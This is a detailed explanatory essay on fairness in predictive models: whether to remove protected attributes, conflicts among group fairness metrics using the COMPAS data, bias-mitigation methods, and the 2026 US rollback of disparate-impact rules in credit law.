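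Nobody in the case could establish exactly how COMPAS used sex, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The state said that everyone answered the same questions and that the tool then compared men with men and women with women. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

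Using race can also make predictions more accurate. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2019 article, Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half the arrests of Black residents are false. A model that ignores race when predicting whether defendants will miss court gives every past arrest the same weight, so it overestimates the risk for Black defendants. A model that used race could give their arrests less weight because those arrests are weaker evidence.

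### The case for removal

Giving a model the protected attribute can also make it copy past prejudice more exactly. In the earlier example of the divided city, a model that used only where people lived reproduced 64% of the past approval gap between groups in its average predictions, and a model that used group membership would reproduce all of it.

An attribute can make predictions more accurate and still be a bad reason for a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm whose customers buy more from white salespeople. An algorithm that maximizes sales will rank white applicants higher if its data includes race, and its predictions will be correct. Another firm finds that women tend to leave management jobs sooner, so its algorithm ranks men higher. Both practices are illegal discrimination in the US. Anyone who defends using race or sex whenever it improves accuracy has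 to explain why these cases are different.

Many people also find it insulting to be judged by their race or sex, even if the statistics are right. With the 61% cutoff, a lender that used group membership would refuse 540 people who would have repaid, and if it were honest, it would have to tell them that their group was the reason. A lender that ignored group membership would also make mistakes, but it would not give anyone's race as the reason for a refusal.

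Regulators may prefer a simple ban because they can't easily tell whether a company is using race to correct a bias or to exploit one. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a policymaker regulating a company with its own aims. They argue that the policymaker could let the company use any predictive input, including race, if the company fully disclosed how its algorithm worked. COMPAS would not have met this demanding condition.

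Using race to estimate kidney function delayed care. Doctors base these estimates partly on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level.

In the US, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size). If the old equation gave 18 before its racial adjustment, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test got an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and did not. In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. The US transplant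 network later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whose eligibility the old equation had delayed.

The 2021 equation tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function by about as much as the old one overestimated it. Removing race therefore changed the consequences of the error for these patients without eliminating it. An underestimate can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to avoid a drug that the patient's kidneys could have handled.

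### Choosing among equally accurate models

Höltgen and Oliver defend removal with a different argument. They start from model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can be about equally accurate. Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants have inputs that give them a 51% chance of repaying. Approving them all would be right 51% of the time and refusing them all 49%, so the lender can reverse a tenth of its decisions and lose only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. If these applicants all belong to a group that makes up half of all applicants, the reversal changes the group's approval rate by 20 percentage points.

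In logistic regression, a common method for turning inputs into a probability, a protected attribute also has the most effect on people near the threshold. The method adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in a group. Adding 0.75 raises a 90% chance to about 95%, but a 50% chance to 68%. A modest average difference between groups can therefore lead to a large difference in decisions.

Höltgen and Oliver used census data from New York to compare two models that predicted from education whether people earned at least $50,000. One model also used sex. For a positive prediction, it required an associate's degree for men and a master's degree for women, and it gave positive predictions to 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. The model without sex had the same requirement for both and gave positive predictions to 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women. Removing sex barely changed accuracy, which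 went from 70.0% to 69.9%.

They then ran fuller tests on two large US census datasets and on records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland, using two types of model and removing sex, race or citizenship, depending on the dataset. Removing the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1% of its original value, and occasionally increased it. It also shrank the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%. For race in the census data, the reduction was around 20%.

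These results are good evidence that including an attribute can increase inequality for almost no gain in accuracy. But a smaller gap in selection rates does not always mean the disadvantaged group is better off. In the example with the 70% cutoff, the model that uses group membership approves all of Group 2 and none of Group 1. The blind model eliminates this gap by refusing everyone, including the 80 people in Group 2 who would have repaid. In the New York data, by contrast, removing the attribute more than doubled women's rate of positive predictions.

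Removing sex from the model helped women in the New York data, where they earned less than men with the same education. It hurt women in the data that Kelley and colleagues used, where the women repaid loans more reliably than otherwise similar men. The two results are compatible because the effect of removal depends on how women's outcomes differ from those of similar men.

Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing models with and without the protected attribute where possible, which requires data on that attribute. They do not claim that removing it is enough to make a model fair, or that developers should always remove it.

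### What decides the direction

Whether a developer should remove a protected attribute depends partly on where the data are biased. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and colleagues, a firm has 100 men and 100 women in sales, and half of each group are strong sellers. Managers rate the men correctly but give every woman the lowest rating.

The firm could use the ratings to predict future sales. In that case, the label is sound, but the input means something different for men and women. Or it could use past sales to predict who will get a good rating, in which case the input is sound and the label is biased. The models would give these predictions for strong sellers:

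| What the model predicts | Uses sex? | Strong man | Strong woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sales, from ratings | No | 100% | 33% |
| Strong sales, from ratings | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| A good rating, from sales | No | 50% | 50% |
| A good rating, from sales | Yes | 100% | 0% |

When the firm predicts sales, removing sex from the model's inputs hurts women. Without it, the model groups all 100 women with the 50 weak men who also got low ratings. Only a third of those 150 people are strong sellers, so the model gives each woman a one-third chance of being one. A model that includes sex ignores women's ratings and gives each woman a 50% chance, which is correct on average. It can't identify which women are strong sellers, because women's ratings contain no information about their sales ability.

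When the firm predicts managers' ratings, removing sex from the model's inputs helps women. Without sex as an input, the model treats strong male and female sellers alike, while a model that includes it learns that managers never give women a good rating.

Using sex makes the predictions fit the labels more closely in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy which case applies and has to find out how the firm produced its ratings and sales figures. Real data may have both problems, for instance if past hiring decisions were biased against women and a year of experience also means something different for women and men. Whether removing sex helps or harms women then depends on which problem is larger.

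How an organization uses a prediction can also reverse the effect of removing a protected attribute. Under an Austrian plan, people with a medium risk of long-term unemployment would get job training, but those with a high risk would not. Being a woman raised an applicant's predicted risk, and the model placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group. After political controversy, Austria's employment service never put the system into use.

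Höltgen and Oliver approximated the system with the Swiss data. Their more flexible model rated 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men as high-risk when it used gender, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it did not. Under the Austrian rule, removing gender would have kept more women eligible for training. If the service had instead reserved training for high-risk people, removing gender would have made some women ineligible.

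## Which measures could replace overall accuracy and attribute removal?

The simplest replacement for a single accuracy figure is disaggregated evaluation, reporting results separately for each group and combination of groups. Someone still has to decide which differences are unfair and what to do about them.

### Reporting results by group

An evaluator has to choose which groups and which errors to report, and should choose the errors based on whom they harm. Creditworthy applicants care most about a lender's false negative rate, while people in a police database have more to fear from false positives.

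Error rates are uncertain for small groups. If a classifier is wrong about 5 of the 25 people in a group, its error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%. With 500 errors among 2,500 people, the interval runs from about 18% to 22%. False negative rates are even less certain because they are calculated only from the actual positives. If only five of the 25 people would repay a loan, the group's false negative rate is based on those five.

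*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recommends statistical methods that account for this uncertainty, especially when the evaluator is testing a specific suspicion. These methods also help when many test cases come from one person, since 100 recordings of one speaker provide less information than one recording each from 100 speakers. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) counts a gap between groups as a violation only if chance is unlikely to explain it. This reduces false alarms but can miss a large, real gap when a group has only 25 members.

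Combining attributes creates smaller groups and more comparisons. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 test cases would average only about five per combination. Even with enough data to test every combination at the usual 5% level, about 51 would look unusual by chance if the classifier worked equally well for all of them. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) chooses which combinations to display by ranking them on both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

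Evaluators often drop the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which hides the people the analysis was supposed to find. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead fits a statistical model to all the groups together, so results for related groups help to estimate performance in a small one. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those calculated separately for each group, even for groups of fewer than 25. But if a classifier fails only on one rare combination, using results from related groups could make that failure look smaller than it is.

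### What each standard protects and permits

Once the results are available, an evaluator needs a standard for judging them. The main candidates protect different things.

| Standard | What it protects | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Each group's share of loans, jobs or places, even if the labels are biased | Choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another |
| Equal error rates | People with the same actual outcome, who face the same chance of a mistake in every group | Scores that mean different things in different groups |
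| Calibration by group | The meaning of a score | Vague scores that hide a group's best candidates |
| Best performance for the worst-off group | The group with the highest error rate | Remaining gaps, and large losses for other groups |

Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 70 in each group would repay. A lender could approve exactly those 70 in Group 1 and pick 70 people at random in Group 2, of whom about 49 would repay. The selection rates are equal, but the lender rejects about 21 people in Group 2 who would have repaid.

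A bank could also discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that scores applicants only by zip code and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. But if most Black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many it would have approved if it had looked at their finances.

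Under the worst-off standard, the best classifier is the one whose highest group error rate is lowest. The earlier classifier misclassified 1% of a group of 900 and 30% of a group of 100. A classifier that misclassified 25% of the larger group and 29% of the smaller one would rank above it, although its overall error rate would be 25.4% instead of 3.9%. Few people would accept that trade, so a developer might combine this standard with a limit on the loss of overall accuracy.

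### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains why an imperfect classifier cannot meet several of these standards at once when base rates differ. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked positive who truly have the outcome.
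- TPR is the true positive rate, which equals one minus the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* are actual positives, and the classifier correctly marks TPR × *pN* of them. For each of these true positives, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* actual negatives gives the rate:

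FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Actual positives | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 800 |
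| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Raising Group 2's false positive rate to 20% without changing its TPR would produce 160 false positives. Its PPV would then be 50%, so a positive result would be much weaker evidence in Group 2 than in Group 1. A perfect classifier avoids this conflict because it has no false positives, but it would still not have equal selection rates, since it would select 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

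Equal PPV differs slightly from calibration by group, because calibrated scores can still give unequal PPVs at a threshold if one group has more people far above it. Chouldechova cites a separate proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration conflicts with a version of equal error rates based on average scores.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts give these results:

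| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

COMPAS risk scores had similar accuracy for Black and white defendants, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, argued that the right comparison was predictive value, which was roughly equal for the two groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

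The formula shows how both sides' numbers could be correct. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even with identical PPVs and TPRs, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, partly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 52% of the white defendants who did.

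Critics also said that ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at a higher one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious mistake. ProPublica's dataset included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affected the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

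Chouldechova shows why false positive rates matter to defendants even if the scores are equally predictive. Suppose a higher-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence. At ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of about 2.6 months longer than white defendants (12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)).

### When groups have different risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a gap in false positive rates may result only from how risk is distributed in each group, not from poor or unfair decisions. They would usually apply the same risk threshold to everyone, based on costs and benefits. If detaining someone before trial costs *c* and preventing a violent crime is worth *b*, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is at least *c*/*b*. If preventing the crime is worth four times the cost of detention, the threshold is 25%.

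A group's false positive rate depends on people far from the decision threshold as well as those near it. Suppose 500 defendants in a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 100 of them, for a false positive rate of 20%. The police then start arresting more people from the same group for minor drug offenses. This adds 500 low-risk defendants, whom the court releases and who do not reoffend. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although the court has not changed how it treats anyone and the group is arguably worse off.

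In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk and found that equalizing false positive rates at the lowest social cost would require detention thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text reverses these figures, but their argument works only in this order.) Courts would detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify detention. They would also release some Black defendants above the 25% threshold, and because most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the resulting harm.

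A higher false positive rate also does not prove that a model has worse information about a group. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but this lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

This is a good argument against treating every gap as proof of bias or forcing every gap to zero, but a weaker one for ignoring gaps. The estimated risks come from arrests, which may not measure offending equally well in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and chose violent offenses partly because researchers consider those arrests less biased. They also note that a single threshold is right only if the harms are the same for everyone, and that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm. The argument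 continues, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the treatment of base rates as one of two main statistical criticisms of ProPublica's study.

The objection also has less force in face recognition. When software mistakes one woman for another more often than it mistakes one man for another, the gap reflects how well the software distinguishes faces, not differences in how often people commit crimes.

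### Changing the training or the thresholds

A developer who wants to narrow a gap can give some training examples more weight. In the divided city, a lender had approved 80% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, or 60% overall. To remove the link between group and approval, the developer divides the overall rate of each outcome by its rate within the group:

| | Approved in the past | Refused in the past |
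|---|---|---|
| Weight in Group 1 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 40/20 = 2 |
| Weight in Group 2 | 60/40 = 1.5 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

In the weighted data, both groups have an approval rate of 60%, so using the applicant's area as a proxy for group would not make a model more accurate on these data. The weighting is a sensible correction if prejudice caused the original gap. If the labels instead recorded repayment, and Group 2 did repay less often, the same weights would make the model overestimate how often Group 2 repays.

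In worst-group training, the developer repeatedly measures the model's loss in each group, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and retrains, until the highest loss stops falling. In the earlier example, where the right answer was −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the rest, this produces a prediction of 0 instead of −1. The minority's loss halves, but the average loss rises from 0.2 to 1. On the CelebA photographs, however, Gourabathina and colleagues greatly improved accuracy for the worst group without lowering average accuracy.

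Another option is to keep the scores and use a different threshold for each group. In the earlier example of thin credit files, the lender used a threshold of 82% and approved 100 people in Group 1 and nobody in Group 2. With a threshold of 75% for Group 2, it would approve 100 people in that group, 80 of whom would repay. Given the lender's costs, those 100 loans would lose about as much as 11 repaid loans earn. Selection rates would then be equal, but the false negative rate would be 47% in Group 2 and 37% in Group 1, so equal error rates would require another threshold.

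Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a chosen balance of selection rates, because they change the least certain decisions first. Approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, while approving someone with a 20% chance reduces it by 0.6. The developer can also add a "do no harm" rule, under which nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval they would otherwise have had.

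### Hiding the attribute at decision time

US law restricts group-specific thresholds in many settings, so some developers use the protected attribute only during training, to penalize the model for unequal selection rates. The deployed model does not receive the attribute, but Lipton and colleagues show that it can equalize selection rates by using other features as proxies for it.

In one experiment, researchers invented 2,000 job candidates and a set of past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers had hired more men. Women also tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model relied on experience and was 96% accurate. A model trained to equalize hiring rates learned to favor long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men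 with much less.

Hair length is an unrealistic input for hiring decisions, so Lipton and colleagues also used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's program. They simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, a model trained to narrow the gap in admission rates rejected 43 students in the test data who would otherwise have been admitted, including five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. Using separate thresholds for men and women made admission rates slightly more equal at the same accuracy.

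In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found the same mechanism in neural networks that analyze faces. Using pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling and being young, they trained networks to predict one attribute while equalizing selection rates across the other. As they increased the penalty for unequal rates, the protected attribute became easier to recover from the network's internal representation in 71 of 72 tests, and the increase was statistically significant in 62.

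Lohaus and colleagues tested whether the networks used this information by building a second network with separate outputs for the task and for gender. A weighted sum of the two outputs closely reproduced the original network's decisions. The researchers then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions when the task was to predict whether people had labeled a face attractive, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network from a different random starting point. Few decisions changed on the smiling task, so the extent of the problem varies by task.

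The cause is not peculiar to neural networks. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, describe a mathematical result about models that predict a number. If such a model can't receive the protected attribute but has to produce the same distribution of predictions for both groups, the most accurate version implicitly infers the attribute. It uses the difference

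P(Group 1 | *x*)/P(Group 1) − P(Group 2 | *x*)/P(Group 2)

where *x* stands for the other inputs. In the divided city, this is 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 for someone in the north and −1.6 for someone in the south. Simply guessing each person's group and correcting the prediction accordingly generally fails to equalize the results.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, avoid this problem with a method that has a different goal. They train a model with the protected attribute, then enter the same value of it for everyone when making decisions. Finally, they add a constant to all the scores to make the decisions as accurate as possible. In the divided city, the trained model's scores would depend only on group membership, not on area, so all applicants would get the same score once the same group was entered for everyone.

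This stops other inputs from acting as proxies for the attribute, but it doesn't correct biased inputs. In the sales example, managers gave every woman the lowest rating, whatever her ability. If the firm entered "male" for everyone, the model would treat each woman as a man with the lowest rating and predict that she had no chance of being a strong seller. Removing sex from the inputs gave her a one-third chance. Ghili and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gives up calibration.

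### Do the methods help anyone?

Recent comparisons have not found a method that works best everywhere. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested methods on several image datasets and found that well-tuned ordinary training often matched or beat methods designed for fairness. Randomly altering the training images, a common technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. For data in tables, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that traditional methods such as reweighting consistently beat newer ones that use a large language model to make predictions and give it examples chosen to improve fairness.

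A smaller gap between groups doesn't show which group gained. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with corresponding losses for another. That may be acceptable if the losing group previously had an unfair advantage.

A classifier can also reach equality by making one group worse off without helping anybody, which philosophers call leveling down. If a lender wrongly refuses 6% of creditworthy applicants in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2, it can equalize the rates by refusing more creditworthy applicants from Group 1. Equalizing an error rate can even raise it in both groups. This happened in a test on artificial data, where *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) required a classifier to equalize the share of its positive decisions that were wrong.

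Supporters of group standards can reply that these are reasons to choose a better target. Harming a group that is doing well doesn't improve a classifier's rating under the worst-off standard, and a "do no harm" rule protects individual members of the disadvantaged group. An evaluator can also publish each group's error rates before and after a change, so that readers can see whether any group's errors rose as the gap shrank.

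### Counting what decisions do to people

Error rates don't measure what happens to people after a decision. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use a risk score to decide which offenders need help to avoid reoffending. A false positive there may bring someone extra support, while a false positive in sentencing may bring a longer prison term. A group with a higher false positive rate could therefore benefit in the first setting and be harmed in the second.

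In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that designers should start from the consequences of decisions. In their example of diabetes screening, a test helps people who have the disease and inconveniences those who don't. If there are enough tests for everyone, each person should get one when their risk is high enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the inconvenience. Requiring equal false positive rates across groups could mean testing people who are better off without a test, or skipping people who need one.

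College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about the goals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They prove that several popular fairness definitions almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another possible policy. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats those definitions as goals in themselves, although the college might not be legally allowed to adopt the better policy.

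Judging consequences requires someone to put a value on them. In the earlier example of two groups with 90% accuracy, the lender approved ten people in Group 1 who would default and refused ten in Group 2 who would have repaid. Suppose an unjustified refusal does one unit of harm to an applicant. If a loan that someone can't repay does three units of harm to the borrower, Group 1 suffers 30 units and Group 2 suffers 10. If such a loan does only half a unit of harm, Group 1 suffers 5 units and Group 2, which still suffers 10, is worse off. A lender that chose these values could therefore make either group look better treated. An outsider with the same records can check an error rate without agreeing on the values.

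## What does the law require, and how do lenders measure groups they may not record?

US law has offered two ways to challenge a lender's model that approves fewer Black applicants than white applicants. A disparate-treatment claim will usually fail if the model doesn't receive race as an input, but a disparate-impact claim can still succeed, even if the lender meant no harm. In 2026, federal regulators stopped recognizing disparate-impact claims under the main US law against credit discrimination, and opponents are challenging that decision in court.

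### How a disparate-impact claim works

The idea comes from employment law. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate.

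In a lending case, the plaintiff has to identify a practice and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender could have met that need equally well in a less harmful way, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a car lender's model uses an applicant's income and debts, and the default rate of former students at the applicant's college. An alternative model replaces that default rate with the applicant's own record of paying rent.

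| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 70% | 69% |
| Black applicants approved | 50% | 58% |
| Approved borrowers who default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Neither model uses protected attributes, so neither involves disparate treatment. But under a disparate-impact test, keeping the current model could be unlawful because the alternative exists. Switching would raise the Black approval rate from 71% of the white rate to 84%. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough guide that US agencies adopted for employment decisions in 1978, a ratio below 80% is evidence of a disparate impact.

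The lender might reply that the alternative doesn't work as well, since it produces about ten more defaults per 10,000 loans. Courts have no fixed number for how much extra risk a lender must accept, so a real dispute would be largely about that last row.

Developers can look for alternatives by training many models with different inputs and settings, then comparing approval rates by group among those that predict about equally well. Höltgen and Oliver's work on equally accurate models suggests that this search will often find one. Searching requires data on race, or estimates of it, even though the finished model uses neither. Developers can narrow the gap by replacing an input with a better one or by penalizing unequal approval rates during training, but Lipton and colleagues found that the penalty can push a blind model to use other inputs as proxies.

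### The end of the "effects test" in federal credit rules

The Federal Reserve Board, which originally wrote the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, brought disparate impact into credit regulation in 1977. According to the CFPB, the board added a footnote stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The board relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

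President Trump moved to end this approach in April 2025. Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give enforcing it a low priority. In November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed and published it on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

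The rule also narrows the exception for special credit programs, which lets lenders openly consider protected attributes to help people who would otherwise not get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer restrict these programs by race, color, national origin or sex. If they use another protected attribute, such as religion, they need evidence that each participant would be denied credit because of that attribute. A separate exception in the act itself still lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, so US credit law has never required lenders to ignore every protected attribute.

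The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also enforces the credit act against some lenders, followed on August 7. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact cases in any context. It also gave up the broader theory that discrimination can be an "unfair" practice under general consumer protection law. A majority of commissioners had first adopted that theory in an October 2022 case against a car dealer. The agency will still pursue intentional discrimination in credit, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) explains.

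The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, had already sued the CFPB over its revised ECOA rule in Washington, DC, on May 27. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software. Both companies therefore have expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported the same day that the new suit widened an ongoing legal battle.

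### Does the credit act cover unintended effects?

The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the credit act. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its wording refers to the results of actions as well as the motives for them, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a result. The CFPB finds no such language in the credit act, which makes it illegal to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race.

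Opponents have a good counterexample in the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending. It also simply forbids businesses to "discriminate", and the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the same part of the act exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that Congress would not have needed this exemption if the act covered only intentional discrimination. The exceptions in the credit act, by contrast, permit things that could otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status.

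Opponents also point out that courts setting punitive damages under the credit act must consider how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that intent ranges from recklessness to deliberate purpose.

The congressional reports are harder for the CFPB to answer, since the Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress reenacted the whole act in 1976, as the CFPB's own history of it notes. This weakens the objection from some supporters of the new rule that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. The CFPB's better argument is that a committee report is not a law, and that courts now give a statute's text much more weight than they did in the 1970s.

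The Supreme Court has not decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding. The CFPB says none of the four analyzed the text closely. In the first lawsuit, NFHA (2026) and the other plaintiffs argue that the CFPB's new reading contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. Judges will have to decide for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should not defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

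### Does the test force lenders to consider race?

The argument about wording reflects a disagreement about whether disparate-impact law prevents discrimination or causes it. The CFPB and the FTC argue that a company that fears a lawsuit will adjust its decisions until the racial totals look right. Both cite Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that disparate-impact law often makes employers evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and make decisions because of those outcomes. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the federal government cannot constitutionally coerce employers into adopting policies motivated by race.

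This objection is strong when a lender responds to a gap by setting a lower threshold for one group, which already counts as disparate treatment. It is weaker when the lender replaces a college's default rate with rent records, because the new model applies to everyone in the same way and may measure individual reliability better. Scalia's reasoning would still apply if the lender chose the model because of its effect on Black applicants. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why a lender may change a model to earn more money but not to stop rejecting creditworthy people from one group.

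The FTC also objects that the theory has no limits, because almost every practice affects some groups differently. That objection would be decisive if a gap alone proved discrimination, but a lender can defend a practice that meets a business need. The FTC says this defense gives companies little protection in practice, and that cautious companies act as though it did not exist.

Opponents of the rule told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They also said the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race. Some added that credit is unlike college admissions because approving one borrower doesn't take a place from another. (That holds only while the lender has money left to lend.) The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability might discourage the use of AI models that could expand access to credit. It also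 said that if the act doesn't cover neutral practices with unequal effects, that was Congress's choice.

### When is a proxy still illegal?

The CFPB's new commentary on the act permits neutral criteria unless they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. A lender that chose certain zip codes to exclude Black applicants would still break the law. In the earlier example of the divided city, a model learned from past approvals to favor people in the north. Using that model would probably be legal under the new commentary if nobody had chosen the area for its racial makeup, even though the area predicted approval only because it revealed the applicant's group.

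The law is less clear when a lender learns from an audit that an input works as a proxy and keeps it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about the constitutional right to equal protection, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply the same standard to lenders, they could find no discriminatory purpose when a lender keeps a proxy because it predicts default. A lender would have more trouble explaining why it kept a proxy that did not improve its predictions.

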